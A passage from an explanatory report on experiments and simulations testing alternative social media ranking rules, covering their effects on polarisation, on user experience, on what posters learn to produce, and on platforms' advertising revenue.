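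The experiment is still the closest public test of the idea behind Facebook's Sparing Sharing proposal. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Yet the engagement feed did not significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study reacted to toxic or outraged posts, which suggests that the reactions promoting them came from a small group.

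Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built their own imitation of an engagement feed. Users enjoyed that feed less than the diversified one, but this does not show that the diversified feed would beat one that a large company had spent years refining.

### Five alternatives on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested several ranking rules at once on the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. The team chose three of the rules through a competition among researchers and added two of its own. The sample of 9,386 people included a control group that kept each platform's normal ranking.

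The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, which is how much people prefer their own party's supporters to the other party's. The index combined warmth ratings with questions about being friends with people from the other party.

| Rule | What it did to the feed | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
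| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

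Together, the five rules reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which is not obviously an improvement.

The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance and found significant changes in three. They found none in news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive if the rules did nothing, so the polarisation result would be weak evidence on its own. It is more credible because all five rules moved the index in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size.

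Diverse Approval is the closest of the five rules to bridging-based ranking, but it used a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like instead of their actual ratings. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how a feed would work if real members of both parties had to approve a post. None of the five rules limited the weight given to hyperactive users.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the three platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that users may have valued the posts that were replaced. The rule that moved compassionate posts up and insults down reduced polarisation without a significant decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

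### How more active readers change the ranking for others

These field experiments altered what individual participants saw, but the participants' reactions did not change the ranking for everyone else. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small website to study this feedback loop. Participants saw ten articles about the same event, each with a political label, and had to click on one. They then said whether they would like or share it.

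In the first stage, 432 people saw the articles in random order. The researchers used their choices to fit a model in which the chance of clicking on an article is proportional to

β^(10 − r) × C

Here r is the article's position and C measures how often people with the reader's views choose articles with that slant. The best value of β was 1.09, so readers were about 2.2 times (1.09^9) as likely to click an article in first place as the same article in tenth. People with the most extreme views liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

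In the second stage, the choices of 1,534 people changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. One version gave an article a point for each click and showed everyone the same list. The other added 100 points for a like or share, and kept separate lists for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers.

The bonus gives more influence to people who react more. If an extreme group and a moderate group each click on 100 articles and only clicks count, each contributes 100 points. With a bonus of 100 points for each article liked or shared, an extreme group that likes or shares 50% of its articles contributes 100 + 50 × 100 = 5,100 points, while a moderate group that likes or shares 35% contributes 3,600. The extreme group has 42% more influence, though it is no larger and reads no more.

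Under the second version, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices hardly changed. This is good evidence that the two features together can draw people towards more extreme articles, but the experiment did not test either one alone. In the researchers' simulations, separate lists had a larger effect than the bonus. Participants also had to choose an article, whereas someone using a real feed can ignore all ten or close the site.

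### Simulated platforms

Simulations let researchers change a whole platform, which they can rarely do in real life. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by a language model. They took the users' ages, politics, religion and interests from a survey of American voters and had the model turn these into short biographies.

At each of 10,000 steps, the software picked a random user, who could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers. The network soon resembled a real one in some ways. The top tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts.

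The researchers then tried six redesigns. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Design | Followers of the most-followed user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | 56 | Strongly partisan users gained more influence relative to others |
| Less-reposted posts favoured | 132 | No measurable change in partisan divisions |
| Posts from the other party favoured | 188 | Little change |
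| Empathy and reasoning favoured | 168 | Weaker link between partisanship and influence |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Slightly more following and reposting |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

Favouring empathy and reasoning also raised the share of links that ran between the parties from 8% to 13%, though people still mostly followed their own side. These percentages are derived from a measure of separation, the share of links between parties minus the share within them, which moved from −0.84 to −0.74.

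Larooij and Törnberg conclude that social media's problems may come more from how people share posts and gain followers than from ranking algorithms. They describe their original network as having no recommendation algorithm, but half the posts each user saw were popular ones from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. When they put those posts in chronological order, the most-followed user lost almost three quarters of their followers. These results suggest that ranking strongly affects how concentrated attention is. Their conclusion is better supported for partisan separation, which no redesign changed much.

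All of this assumes that language models react to posts much as people do. Larooij and Törnberg obtained the same broad patterns with three different models, which makes it less likely that one model's quirks explain them. But the models could share faults. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) notes that simulated users have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour and write posts that are too alike, a serious problem in a study of how hostile posts spread. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) says the field has a "validation crisis" because researchers have few good ways to check such simulations against real behaviour.

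In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared part of their simulation with an experiment on people. They showed simulated users 40 posts at a time and added two news posts to some feeds. News accounted for 1.1% of their reactions in the unaltered feed, 7.6% when the two posts were placed randomly, and 40.8% when they were at or near the top.

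The effect of adding news was in the same direction as in the human experiment, but the researchers did not check the much larger effect of position against human results. The model's bias toward the first few posts may have a different cause from a person's, because the model received all 40 posts in one piece of text, whereas a person may stop scrolling before the fortieth. The researchers also left out 1,165 of their 15,000 simulated users because those users never reacted to anything. On a real site, such silent readers are a large part of the audience.

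### What posters learn

An experiment on a few thousand readers leaves the supply of posts almost unchanged. If a politician has a million followers and 100 of them join a study, hiding the politician's posts from all 100 reduces the audience by 0.01%. The politician will probably never notice and has no reason to write differently.

Clementson argues that this is a major omission, because a ranking rule also affects what people post. They learn what kind of post spreads and, over time, produce more of it, which changes the posts available to everyone, including people who use a chronological feed. A short experiment could therefore find no effect on readers' beliefs even though the rule was making the whole platform worse.

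Suppose 10% of posts are hostile and the ranking gives each of them twice as many views as any other post. Hostile posts then get 18% of views. If posters notice and make 20% of their posts hostile, that share rises to 33%. Removing the boost for a few volunteers would reduce the hostile share of what they see to 20%, a drop of 13 percentage points. Removing it for everyone might lead posters to return to making 10% of their posts hostile, which would reduce the share to 10%, a drop of 23 points.

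Clementson's article is a commentary, and direct evidence of this learning is harder to find than evidence about readers. One example is the Polish party that told Facebook it had made more of its posts negative after the 2018 ranking change. Stray and colleagues expect that adopting their rules across a platform would reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt. This is plausible, but posters could also learn to satisfy a new rule without becoming more constructive, for example by phrasing an attack in compassionate language.

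Surveys of participants also miss how a change in one person's reposts affects what their followers see. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a model to estimate that the debate would split less sharply into separate camps if everyone on X had a chronological feed. Surveys of individual attitudes could not detect this effect. Its estimated size depends on the model's assumptions, and outside researchers cannot check it by switching a whole platform to a new feed.

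### The cost to platforms

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, which depends on how much time people spend on their sites. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this is why they rank posts by engagement. A company is therefore unlikely to adopt a ranking rule that makes readers less hostile if it also makes them leave.

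Chronological feeds have a clear cost. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own randomised tests, in which people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found more engagement with the algorithmic feed too. More selective changes seem to cost less. Stray and colleagues measured these average changes in active time:

| Platform | Change in minutes per day |
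|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 |
| Reddit | −0.20 |
| X | +0.32 |

These changes are small for one person, but across 100 million users, a loss of 0.37 minutes a day would total more than 600,000 hours, enough for a company that sells advertisements to notice. The increase on X suggests that its existing feed did not maximize even the time people spent on the site. The effect also depended on the rule, since Diverse Approval reduced time on X while the other four appeared to increase it. The extension worked only on computers, so the researchers could not tell whether people offset these changes on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

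Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, but their study was too small to rule out a change that would matter commercially. When they moved hostile posts down, participants liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If those differences were real, X would have lost about a sixth of its likes and over a third of its reposts.

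A company might accept fewer reactions if people kept coming back. Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment was long enough for users to settle into new habits, which they estimate takes about three months. Brady argues that pursuing short-term engagement is bringing diminishing returns as people begin to use social media less, and that a more representative feed could help keep them. Users in the Bluesky experiment enjoyed their feeds more, which is consistent with this, but people may enjoy a feed more and still spend less time on it. An eight-week study also cannot show whether they would stay for years.
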